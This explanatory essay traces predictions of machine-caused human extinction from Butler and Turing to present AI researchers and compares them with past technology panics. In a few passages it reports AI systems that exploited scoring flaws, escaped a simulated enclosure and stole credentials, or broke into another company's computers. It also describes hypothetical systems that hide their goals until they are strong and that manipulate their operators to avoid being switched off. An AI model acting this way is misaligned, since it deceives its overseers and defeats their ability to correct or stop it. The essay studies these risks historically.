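# Why predictions of human extinction by machines recur, and how they compare with past technology panics

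## What is being predicted when people say machines will wipe us out

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public post accusing the company and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The next day his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills every human within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

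People have predicted since the nineteenth century that machines would displace or destroy humanity, and they have made equally dark forecasts about other technologies, including nuclear weapons. This history raises the questions of why the prediction about machines keeps recurring and whether its recurrence is evidence for or against it. A sceptic takes the repetition as a sign of a habit of mind, while someone who shares the alarm can answer that a warning may come early many times and still be right in the end. People mean very different things by "AI could wipe us out", and the two sides cannot settle their disagreement until they are discussing the same claim.

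### Extinction and the outcomes people confuse with it

Extinction is the death of every human being. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use the word in this strict sense and stress that a catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived.

Nuclear war is the standard example of mass death without extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of research on what could kill everyone, cites an estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, largely through famine after smoke blocks the sunlight. Even then, roughly 3 billion would survive, and another modelling team expects much less smoke. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025)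 that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave over 800,000 survivors. He thinks a few thousand would be enough to revive the species. Anyone predicting extinction has to explain how those last people would die, including communities that would isolate themselves as soon as they saw the danger. One of the few mechanisms Vermeer's team found that might kill them is the deliberate release of a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases far stronger than carbon dioxide, enough to leave no habitable place on Earth.

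Collapse is the lasting loss of government, industry and communications while many people remain alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes how a "wildfire" pandemic could cause it by spreading so fast that food, water, power and policing break down. The survivors might rebuild within a generation, take several centuries, or never recover.

Disempowerment is the hardest outcome to picture, because humans could survive it but lose the ability to decide their own future. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain it with a cup of coffee. A shopper can buy one today because farmers, hauliers and baristas work for wages, and the shopper earns a wage to spend. If AI does all of that work more cheaply, people lose their wages, and there is less and less reason to produce what they want. In the mild version, humans stay prosperous while their share of spending and decisions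 shrinks towards nothing. In the severe version, they cannot outbid machines for land and energy, which Kulveit and colleagues think could end in extinction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts these gradual scenarios with older accounts in which AI seizes control suddenly, then criticises the gradual ones.

None of these outcomes implies another, yet writers on the subject often put the permanent ones together under the heading "existential catastrophe". The arithmetic matters when they attach numbers. If *E* is the event that at least one of extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment occurs, then

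P(*E*) ≥ P(extinction),

so a person's figure for existential catastrophe is only a ceiling on that person's figure for extinction. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's widely cited estimate of about 5 percent by 2070, which Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, reached for a catastrophe of misaligned AI, concerns the "full disempowerment of humanity". Hubinger's 10 percent concerns the death of everyone. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, joined the September discussion with the phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quotes, and which leaves the reader to guess how much of the worry falls inside the brackets.

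### Robots, software and superintelligence

A robot is a machine with a body, whereas most present warnings concern AI systems that are software. These run on computers in data centres and act by producing text, code and commands to other programs. A superintelligence is a system, with or without a body, that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. CBS News describes superintelligence as "still-theoretical", but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that an AI does not need to exceed all human capabilities to become very dangerous, only "enough of them".

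Headlines and cartoons still tend to feature robots. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) is sceptical and concerns software, but it has "bots" in its title and mentions the *Terminator* films in its second paragraph. The psychologist Steven Pinker, objecting to such fears in 2015, wrote of "superhumanly intelligent robots" deposing their masters. The robot image probably persists because film-makers gave the public its picture of the danger, and a metal skeleton is far easier to illustrate than a process on a rented server. Some reports also describe programs as if they had bodies. In the Los Angeles Times column, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains of reports about "rogue agents who escape from their cages".

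The people who issued the September warnings were talking about software. Hubinger said in a follow-up post that current models pose "low" risk, and that he feared superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Coxon spoke of systems that could "hack anything". The incident people had in mind also involved software. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. People also disagree about whether software could kill everyone without robots to do the physical work.

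### Misalignment and the paperclip example

The usual explanation for why such a system would harm people is misalignment, which means that the system pursues ends its makers and users did not intend. The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), in which a well-meaning team designing a superintelligence mistakenly gives it the top goal of making paperclips.

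The system acquires metal, then factories, then the energy to run them, because each lets it make more paperclips. It stops people who might switch it off, because that would reduce output. Farmland and human bodies are also made of atoms it can use. In Bostrom's telling, the system turns the whole Earth, and then growing stretches of space, into paperclip factories. People die without the system bearing them any grudge, because nothing in its goal gives it a reason to spare them.

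Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, objected in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017) that a computer that "wants" paperclips must have emotions. This seems to miss the point of the example, since a chess program pursues checkmate without feeling anything. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same argument in general terms. They argue that extra resources and continued operation help with many tasks, so a system that is good at choosing effective actions may try to secure them. They also caution, as popular versions do not, that not every capable system must behave this way. Its behavior depends on its objective and on the limits its makers set. A reader can accept every step of the paperclip story and still doubt that anyone will build a system with one boundless goal and no restraints.

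Misalignment also occurs on a small scale. Anthropic trained a model in an environment where it could exploit flaws in the scoring of its work, and the model later broke out of a simulated enclosure and stole credentials while trying to finish an assigned task, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026). The test was controlled and hurt nobody, but it shows that the gap between what designers reward and what they intend is already an engineering problem. Disaster could also happen without misalignment, because a system that does exactly what its user asks is dangerous if the user asks it to create a plague.

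### A story, a conditional warning, a dated forecast, a probability

People say all of this in different registers, and whether a prediction has failed depends on which one they chose.

Bostrom used the paperclip story to show that a harmless-sounding goal combined with enormous ability is enough for catastrophe. He did not claim that the story would happen, so the passage of time cannot refute it. His argument would fail if somebody proved that any mind able to remake a planet would also see that the goal was foolish and drop it.

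A conditional warning says that if people build X, then Y will follow. In 2014 Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering in Bristol, gave an unusually complete example, which Shermer quotes. It has five conditions: people build AI equal to a human, the AI comes to fully understand how it works, it improves itself into a superintelligence, the superintelligence starts to consume resources, and people fail to turn it off. Then, Winfield says, "we may well have a problem". His warning would be wrong if all five conditions were met and no problem followed. If nobody ever builds human-level AI, the warning remains untested.

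Winfield meant the chain as reassurance, since every "if" lowers the odds. How much they fall depends on how likely each condition is. If each of five conditions has a 50 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 3 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about 33 percent. Shermer goes further and says that a failure at any point would prevent the apocalypse. That is true only for this chain. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking one pathway leaves the others to be examined.

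A dated forecast says that something will happen by a given time. Coxon's most quoted sentence resembles one, but it is about what could happen. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* (2026) changed to "by 2030" in its headline. If "could" were "will", the sentence would be a forecast with a clear test, and one person alive at the end of the decade would prove it wrong. With "could", the sentence can still have been true if the date passes and people survive, just as a driver who runs a red light and gets home safely could have crashed. In the 2030s somebody will probably cite Coxon as a failed prophet. That will be unfair to him given his wording, though the same wording makes his claim harder to prove wrong than his readers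 supposed.

Hubinger's figure is a stated probability, and survival barely touches it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent expects humanity to live nine times in ten. Take an observer who in 2026 thinks it equally likely that the true risk over the decade is 10 percent or 0.1 percent. If everyone is alive in 2036, the observer should revise the weight on the higher figure from 50 percent to

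0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 47 percent,

which is hardly a refutation. With weather forecasts the remedy is to collect many of them and check that rain follows about one in ten of the "10 percent" days. Extinction allows no such series. The software engineer Jake Gold presses this point: nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, writes Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, and no established field has a record of predicting one. Vermeer told the Los Angeles Times that such estimates are "better understood as prophecies", because each rests on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. Both are good reasons not to read the number as a measurement. They are not reasons to think it too high, since a risk that nobody can measure could as easily be larger than the guess.

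Readers can test a stated probability by examining the reasoning behind it, when the author gives any. Carlsmith breaks his case into six premises: that powerful, goal-directed AI becomes feasible by 2070; that people have strong incentives to build it; that aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; that some misaligned systems seek power over humans; that this grows into full disempowerment; and that such disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. He gives each premise a rough probability and arrives at about 5 percent. A critic who thinks alignment will be easy can dispute the third premise and recalculate the result. Hubinger gave a number and a deadline in his post, but in support he said only that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence.

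### Refuted, averted and open alarms

We should also sort past predictions of catastrophe by what became of them. An alarm is refuted if calculation ruled out the predicted catastrophe or it failed to arrive when it was due. An alarm is averted if people helped prevent the catastrophe by acting on the warning. An alarm is open if the catastrophe has not happened and nobody has ruled it out.

Shermer closed his 2017 essay by citing the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". The world has not ended, but his tally counts averted and open alarms as failures along with false ones. A warning that led people to prevent a disaster counts as a failed prediction, and so does a warning of global nuclear war, even though some 12,500 warheads still exist. Extinction by AI is also an open alarm, partly because the warning is usually about what would happen if someone built a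 superintelligence, and it cannot fail until someone does.

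## How the prediction of machine takeover has changed since 1863

Superintelligence and human extinction were late additions to the prediction of machine takeover. On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter signed "Cellarius" that predicted machines would rule the world and people would live on comfortably under them. The writer was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. He had got a copy of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after reaching the colony, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution.

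### Successors and slaves

In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), Butler treated machinery as a new kingdom of life. He thought usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals, because people keep and improve the machines that serve them best. His example was the watch, which descended from the cumbrous clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. Engineers were also giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler expected to become for machines what intellect is for humans. In his account, people eventually become the inferior race because they keep making improvements that are each worth having, without any machine having to plan it.

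Butler expected machines to domesticate people. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off than before. The machines would be kind because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their young. Butler thought the end of mankind would leave them "as badly off or even worse". He saw that people would lose this protection if machines learned to reproduce without help, but he found that hard to imagine. In this report's terms, he predicted disempowerment. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, lists his letter as the first account of machine intelligence as an existential risk. That is fair only if "existential risk" includes a permanent loss of control.

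It is hard to judge how seriously Samuel Butler meant his 1863 prediction of machine takeover. He called for the destruction of every machine, then added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. He also joked about "a fertile union between two steam engines". He developed the idea at length in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which later writers on computers kept citing.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920, added extinction to the prediction. It also introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Čapek's robots are artificial workers made of synthetic flesh rather than metal. People give them all the work and then weapons, and the robots revolt and kill everyone except one man, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. This is a slave revolt, and it requires robots with enough of an inner life to resent their position. Čapek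 kept Butler's point about dependence, though. The humans have burned the formula for making robots, so the robots face extinction too.

### The first computers and the literal-minded machine

When electronic computers arrived, the public argument was mostly about whether a machine could have a mind. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) reconstructs a quarrel from June 1949. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in a London lecture that no machine would ever write a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it had felt. *The Times* reported this and then got a reply from Alan Turing, a mathematician helping to run the computing laboratory at Manchester. Turing saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He added that a machine's sonnet would be better appreciated by another machine.

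Takeover was a side issue in the quarrel over Turing's programme. A Benedictine monk, Dom Illtyd Trethowan, wrote to the paper urging "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from the programme. He took the idea of takeover from the novel *Erewhon*, warning that even materialists might have to guard themselves against hostile machines, as the people in the novel did. The *British Medical Journal* supposed that Turing had not meant to be taken too seriously.

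Turing raised it himself two years later. In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, he said that if machines came to think better than people, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled", even if someone could still turn off the power. If the danger came at all, he said, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium. In a second talk of about the same date, he said that thinking machines would not die, could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, and would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". At some stage, he said, people should expect them to take control as in *Erewhon*. Turing's machines could improve by learning, instead of relying on humans to breed them over many ages as Butler's did.

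Scholars disagree about how to read Turing's prediction of machine takeover. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called it "comic-strip stuff", while the philosopher Diane Proudfoot read it as gentle mockery that was partly serious. Gonçalves reads it as satire of intellectuals who feared for their standing, written by a man who believed such machines were possible. Gonçalves's reading seems the best supported, since Turing made the same argument every year from 1947 to 1951. It also makes Turing an odd person to cite in support of alarm, because he does not seem to have minded the prospect much.

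The prospect of machine takeover greatly worried Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in, so that they can always correct it. His counterexample was a checkers program that reviewed its record between games and adjusted the weight it gave to pieces, mobility and other factors to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

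Wiener then described how a machine can do harm by following its instructions. A factory owner programs a bottle plant for maximum output and learns six months too late that he should have stopped, by which time unsalable stock has bankrupted him. In a more alarming case, a general staff trains a machine to decide when to launch a nuclear war. It has to use war games, because by the time the machine had enough experience of real wars, humanity would probably be "already wiped out". If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing the nation. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son.

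These cases go wrong only if the machine's purpose differs from what its owner wants and the machine also acts too fast, or too obscurely, for the owner to notice and step in. An owner who checks the warehouse every week loses only some bottles. Wiener thought the second condition would become common, since people might understand a machine's methods only "long after the task which they have been set has been completed".

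Wiener's mechanism differs from Čapek's because nobody in the bottle factory is rebelling. Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), which Muehlhauser includes in his timeline, had already described machines that do harm without rebelling. Its robots, ordered to serve people and guard them from harm, interfere in every part of life and lobotomise those who resist. Wiener also kept the older image of the machine as a slave. He wrote that a slave-owner wants his slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and that the two do not go together. He thought Butler's catastrophe was coming nearer as machines improved. Instead of smashing the machines, as Butler had urged, he advised people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started to make sure beforehand that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

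### Good's intelligence explosion

Irving John Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, supplied the argument on which most present warnings rest. He set it out in a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long paper that is otherwise mostly about memory and meaning in the brain. It runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
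2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers again, and the process would repeat. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

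The third step follows from the first two. The fourth does not follow from anything before it, although Good wrote "unquestionably". A machine that designs better than any human may still be unable to design one much better than itself, and the gains may shrink as the easy improvements run out. Suppose each generation is 10 percent more capable than the one that designed it. After 50 generations capability has grown by a factor of

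1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117.

Now suppose that the first redesign adds 10 percent of the starting level and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain is then

10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 percent,

however many generations follow. Good's premises fit both cases. The mathematician John von Neumann had come close to this point in 1949, in lectures that Muehlhauser quotes. He thought that below some critical level of complexity automata could build only simpler automata, and that above it each could build more complex ones, in a process that "can become explosive". On that view everything depends on where the threshold lies and how much each step yields.

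Good needed a further assumption to explain how people would build the first ultraintelligent machine. He thought it "fairly probable" that if they could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He gave no reason for the factor of two. He also answered an objection from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

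Whether the machine would be dangerous depends on the proviso about docility, which people often leave out. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, quotes the passage but stops just before the proviso. Good himself omitted it when he restated the claim in his conclusions. He was hopeful in 1965 and opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building the machine early. But he also acknowledged that the human race might "become redundant", and in 1959 he had already written that the outcome could be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race". In 1970, in another passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good explained why an off switch might not help. The machine could recommend its own operators, pick older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. According to the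 writer James Barrat, by 1998 Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction".

In Wiener's example, a factory owner loses track of one fast machine whose purpose he chose himself. In Good's intelligence explosion, machines design their successors, so people lose track of the design work too, and any mistake about purpose may pass into machines that no person has examined.

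### From robots back to software

The best-known warnings of the late twentieth century mostly returned to Butler's theme of succession. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines only as clever as humans would have enormous advantages in competition with them. He still wanted to go ahead because, he wrote, a deadly virus or an asteroid would arrive sooner or later, and only a bigger and more competent culture could survive such threats for long. In *March of the Machines* (1997), the British cyberneticist Kevin Warwick imagined a world in 2050 in which machines rule and put people to work. The Australian computer scientist Hugo de Garis, in *The Artilect War* (2005), expected the killing to start with a war among humans over whether to build godlike machines.

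Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to a wide readership in April 2000 with an essay in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He quoted Moravec's claim that biological species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". Joy emphasized that a robot, an engineered organism or a microscopic machine might reproduce (the fear known as "grey goo"), whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also warned that a small group might need little more than knowledge to release one. He proposed that people give up the most dangerous lines of research, a milder version of Butler's war on machines.

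Meanwhile, a smaller group had kept to Good's argument. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted it in his 1993 essay on the *Technological Singularity*, his name for the point at which superhuman intelligence ends the human era. The Singularity Institute, renamed MIRI in 2013, dismissed "robot rebellion" as science fiction because the idea assumes that machines would resent low status as primates do. The institute thought the more plausible danger was that machines would be indifferent to humans, as in the paperclip story.

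Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) combined Wiener's problem with Good's. Bostrom argued that the reasoning in his paperclip story applies to most final goals. He added that a misaligned system might behave well while it was weak and act on its real goal only once people could no longer stop it. This makes Wiener's advice harder to follow, because testing a weak system may reveal little about a strong one. Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1* had used a similar idea, with a program that fakes its own death and gathers power in secret.

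In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no explanation of how AI might cause extinction, which is probably why so many people could sign it.

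In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares argue that nobody can tell which goals a modern AI has acquired in training. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the AI's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Wiener's factory owner at least knew what he had told the machine to do, whereas on Yudkowsky and Soares's account the makers of a superintelligence could choose exactly the right purpose and still have no way to give it to the machine.

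*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, sets the takeover inside a company. AI agents take over the coding and then the research, and each generation helps to build the next. The staff end up reading summaries of work they can no longer follow, and rivalry with China discourages them from slowing down. In one of the scenario's two endings, the agents' misaligned successors kill humanity with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, the company returns to systems it can monitor, and people survive. The idea of an arms race is also old. Muehlhauser quotes a writer named Cade, who argued in 1966 that major nations would have to surrender control to machines or accept domination by nations that had already done so.

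### The forecasts that can be scored

Very few of these predictions can be judged right or wrong. *R.U.R.* and *With Folded Hands* are fiction. Butler called the outcome "simply a question of time" but gave no date. The 2023 sentence is a judgment about priorities. Wiener, Good, Joy, de Garis, Bostrom, and Yudkowsky and Soares all issued conditional warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares state theirs with near certainty but decline to date it, because they consider the outcome easier to foresee than the timing. Nobody has yet built a machine that meets Good's definition, so the warnings that depend on one are untested. Wiener's warning is a partial exception because its condition does not require a superintelligence. The Anthropic model that learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of its work is a small example of what he described.

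Most forecasts that can be checked are about when machines would reach some level of ability. The most famous came from Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, who made them as promises rather than warnings. Turing also made such a forecast in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950).

| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | After five minutes' questioning, an average judge picks out the machine no more than 70 percent of the time | About 2000 | Missed; language models managed it in the 2020s |
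| Simon and Allen Newell, 1958 | A computer is world chess champion | 1968 | Missed; Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Colleagues of Wiener, 1960 | A machine plays master-level chess in 10 to 25 years | 1970–1985 | Met; the machine Belle earned a master's rating in 1983 |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Missed |
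| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating artificial intelligence is substantially solved within a generation | 1990s | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence exist within thirty years | 2023 | Nobody had created one by then; his outer limit was 2030 |

Every forecast listed was too early, except the one about chess that Wiener passed on without endorsing. Simon and Newell missed by 29 years, even on a task with fixed rules and a clear winner. This record is good reason to add years to any date an enthusiast offers for human-level AI. But none of these forecasts concerned what a superintelligent machine would do to people, so their failure is not evidence either way on that question.

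Good's date was wrong, but his description of the first ultraintelligent machine fits the leading AI systems of the 2020s well. He expected it to use a very large artificial neural network, learn partly by reinforcement and handle ordinary language with ease. He was less accurate about hardware. He thought short-range radio might connect the artificial neurons and that large computers would "surely" run at a billion pulses per second by 1980, a speed commercial processors reached in 2000. He also called the machine's arrival by his date only "more probable than not", and if he meant 55 percent, he was hardly more wrong than someone who had said 45 percent.

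Some of the predicted dates have not yet arrived. In 1988 Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, and Turing's thousand-year window has more than nine centuries left. *AI 2027* is the most detailed case, because it attaches figures to particular months. It placed superintelligence at around the end of 2027 and called 2027 the single most likely year for the decisive advances, although the median estimates behind it were later. A self-assessment in early 2026 covered the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but that progress on the quantitative measures had run at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become about 51, moving the same events to the middle of 2029. This is only a rough estimate, because the scenario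 depends on progress speeding up as AI takes over the research.

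## What a technology panic is, and whether fear of AI extinction is one

Sceptics often compare the fear of AI with the fear of bicycles and radio rather than with earlier predictions about thinking machines. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it a "panic" and "not even the first for AI". The computer scientist Andrew Ng wondered whether statements about AI extinction would one day join the old newspaper clippings on Pessimists Archive, a website that collects past alarms over useful inventions. *Fears of Generative AI Reminiscent of Past Moral Panics* (Magid, 2024) places the 2023 extinction statement in a line of such fears going back to Socrates's complaints about writing. Sociologists define "panic" more exactly than these critics do, and their definitions make the comparison easier to judge.

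### Moral panics

A moral panic is a surge of concern in which people define a person, group or thing as a threat to society's values. The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the term in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to seaside fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers, in the early 1960s.

Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, divides Cohen's description of a moral panic into six steps. A threat emerges, and the mass media present it in stereotypes. Editors, bishops and politicians condemn it, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions. The authorities then develop new ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones. Finally, the threat disappears or gets worse. Cohen did not think this sequence was inevitable. He called those cast as the threat "folk devils", and thought the press had created them through its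 normal habits of making news, without any conspiracy.

In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five criteria for recognising a moral panic:

- **Concern:** people worry more than before about the behaviour of some group, as polls, news coverage or lobbying can show.
- **Hostility:** they treat the group as an enemy of respectable society.
- **Consensus:** society, or a sizeable part of it, agrees that the threat is real and serious and that the group is to blame.
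- **Disproportion:** the worry exceeds what the objective harm would justify.
- **Volatility:** the panic erupts and subsides quickly, though the same issue may return.

Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thinks this list omits something essential to Cohen's idea. In a true moral panic, people also question themselves, because they see the bad behaviour as a symptom of a wider problem in society.

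### Orben's cycle and the radio

The psychologist Amy Orben studied the version that concerns inventions. A technology panic, as Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, defines it, is a period in which intense worry about a particular technology grips the general population. Her definition does not mention disproportion, so a population could in principle panic about a technology that deserved it. She argues that these panics repeat in four stages:

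1. **Panic creation.** People worry about a new technology, partly because they assume that it will transform society and that they can do little to steer it.
2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians win attention by taking up the worry, then leave scientists to find the solution.
3. **Wheel reinvention.** The scientists have no theory that carries over from earlier technologies, so they start again with the same basic questions.
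4. **No progress, new panic.** Their results come too slowly to guide policy, a newer technology becomes popular, and the worry moves to that.

Radio is an example of the cycle, though an imperfect one. Americans owned 1.5 million sets in 1923 and 44 million by 1940. By 1936 about nine in ten New York households had a radio, and the children in those homes listened for one to three hours a day. The director of the Child Study Association of America complained of radio in 1935 that "no locks will keep this intruder out".

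In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of several hundred children aged 6 to 16. She judged more than half of them severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, which many consumed "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". She reported that the children who consumed more of them were more nervous and fearful, had worse general health, and ate and slept badly. This link does not show that the dramas harmed the children, since nervous or sickly children may spend more time indoors by the radio. Orben criticises such early studies for treating all children as if they responded alike. But another researcher, Herzog, was already asking in 1941 whether radio's effects depended on a child's age.

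Orben's second stage hardly applies to radio because, she says, scientists had only a small part in that debate. The later stages fit better. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for children's maladjustment. His work helped bring in restrictions on them, but adolescent aggression continued. Researchers then repeated Preston's question about addiction for television, video games and social media. Meanwhile, the fear of radio almost disappeared, and many parents would now be delighted if their child listened to a radio play instead of looking at a phone.

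Orben finds that evidence did not calm the public in any of these cases. People stopped worrying about radio because they had started worrying about something else. The end of a panic is therefore weak evidence that its claims were false.

### Bicycles, coffee houses and television

Some of the old fears were wrong. In the 1890s critics warned cyclists of a disfiguring "bicycle face", according to Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones*. Pessimists Archive (2025) quotes an 1893 prediction that cycling would produce a "round-shouldered, hunched-back race". Anyone could check these claims about cyclists' bodies, and cycling did not produce the predicted hunched backs.

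The fear of coffee houses was better founded. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared worries about AI doom to worries about coffee, and the blogger algon33 replies in *The doomers were right* that coffee houses did breed revolution. Charles II of England thought they would, and in December 1675 he ordered them closed because customers were spreading hostile reports about his government. He withdrew the order within two weeks. In July 1789 Camille Desmoulins called a crowd to arms outside a Paris café, two days before the storming of the Bastille.

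The people who feared political agitation were right that it would come, but most people now think that free political talk was worth the trouble. algon33 makes the same point about textile machines, which did put workers out of their jobs, and about books, which did reduce how often people memorised long poems. He thinks the changes were worth it overall, but admits that the ancients would probably find modern lives impoverished in many ways. People who grew up after a change usually judge it more kindly than people who saw it coming, but extinction would leave nobody to make that later judgment.

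People still disagree about whether television is harmful. An American task force concluded that violence on television was "one major contributory factor" in the country's violent behaviour, although an important earlier study had found that television did not make children more aggressive. Dossier includes television among nine fears that now look "moderately to completely unhinged". A reader commenting below the article replied that television, video games and the internet "are still systematically destroying our families and our culture". More research could settle their disagreement about the facts, but not their disagreement about what a good family life is.

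Dossier's further claim that every transformative technology "arrives wrapped in dread" is too strong. The German broadcaster DW gives nuclear energy as an exception in the years around 1957, when Germany built its first research reactor. Because people do not fear every new machine, their fear of a particular one still needs explaining.

### How well the fear of AI extinction fits

Fear of AI extinction fits the criterion of concern well. Thousands of people have signed open letters calling for a pause in AI development. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, list headlines such as "We have started losing control of AI. It's time to shut it down". Media coverage also follows the pattern Cohen described, including the use of a stereotype, the killer robot. But protest posters also show surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use, so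 a count of people alarmed about AI would include many who have never worried about extinction.

Hostility is harder to assess. Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, finds it difficult to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil. Activists have certainly shown anger. Some threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and others vandalised an AI research institute in Montreal. But their targets belong to a wealthy industry that can respond to its critics, unlike the teenagers who were Cohen's folk devils.

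Goode and Ben-Yehuda require consensus only within a sizeable part of society, so this criterion is easy to meet. Even so, LeCun, Ng and Andreessen publicly reject the fear. Garland thinks open conflict between groups of comparable power resembles a culture war more than a moral panic.

News coverage of AI extinction surged in May 2023 and September 2026. Cohen allowed for cases in which something that has existed for years "suddenly appears in the limelight", so a critic could fairly call each surge a panic. But the argument behind the coverage has lasted from Wiener and Good to the present, and this persistence is what Orben's cycle fits worst. In that cycle, researchers forget what their predecessors learned and begin again with each new device. Later writers on AI instead built on earlier ones, and for some sixty years people have kept worrying about thinking machines rather than moving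 on to the next invention.

The largest difference is in what people fear. Radio's critics feared that children would grow up nervous or badly behaved. Orben cites an observation that critics of a new medium are "interestingly immune" to the harm they describe. Preston, for example, worried about children's sleep rather than her own. People who predict extinction, by contrast, expect to die along with everyone else.

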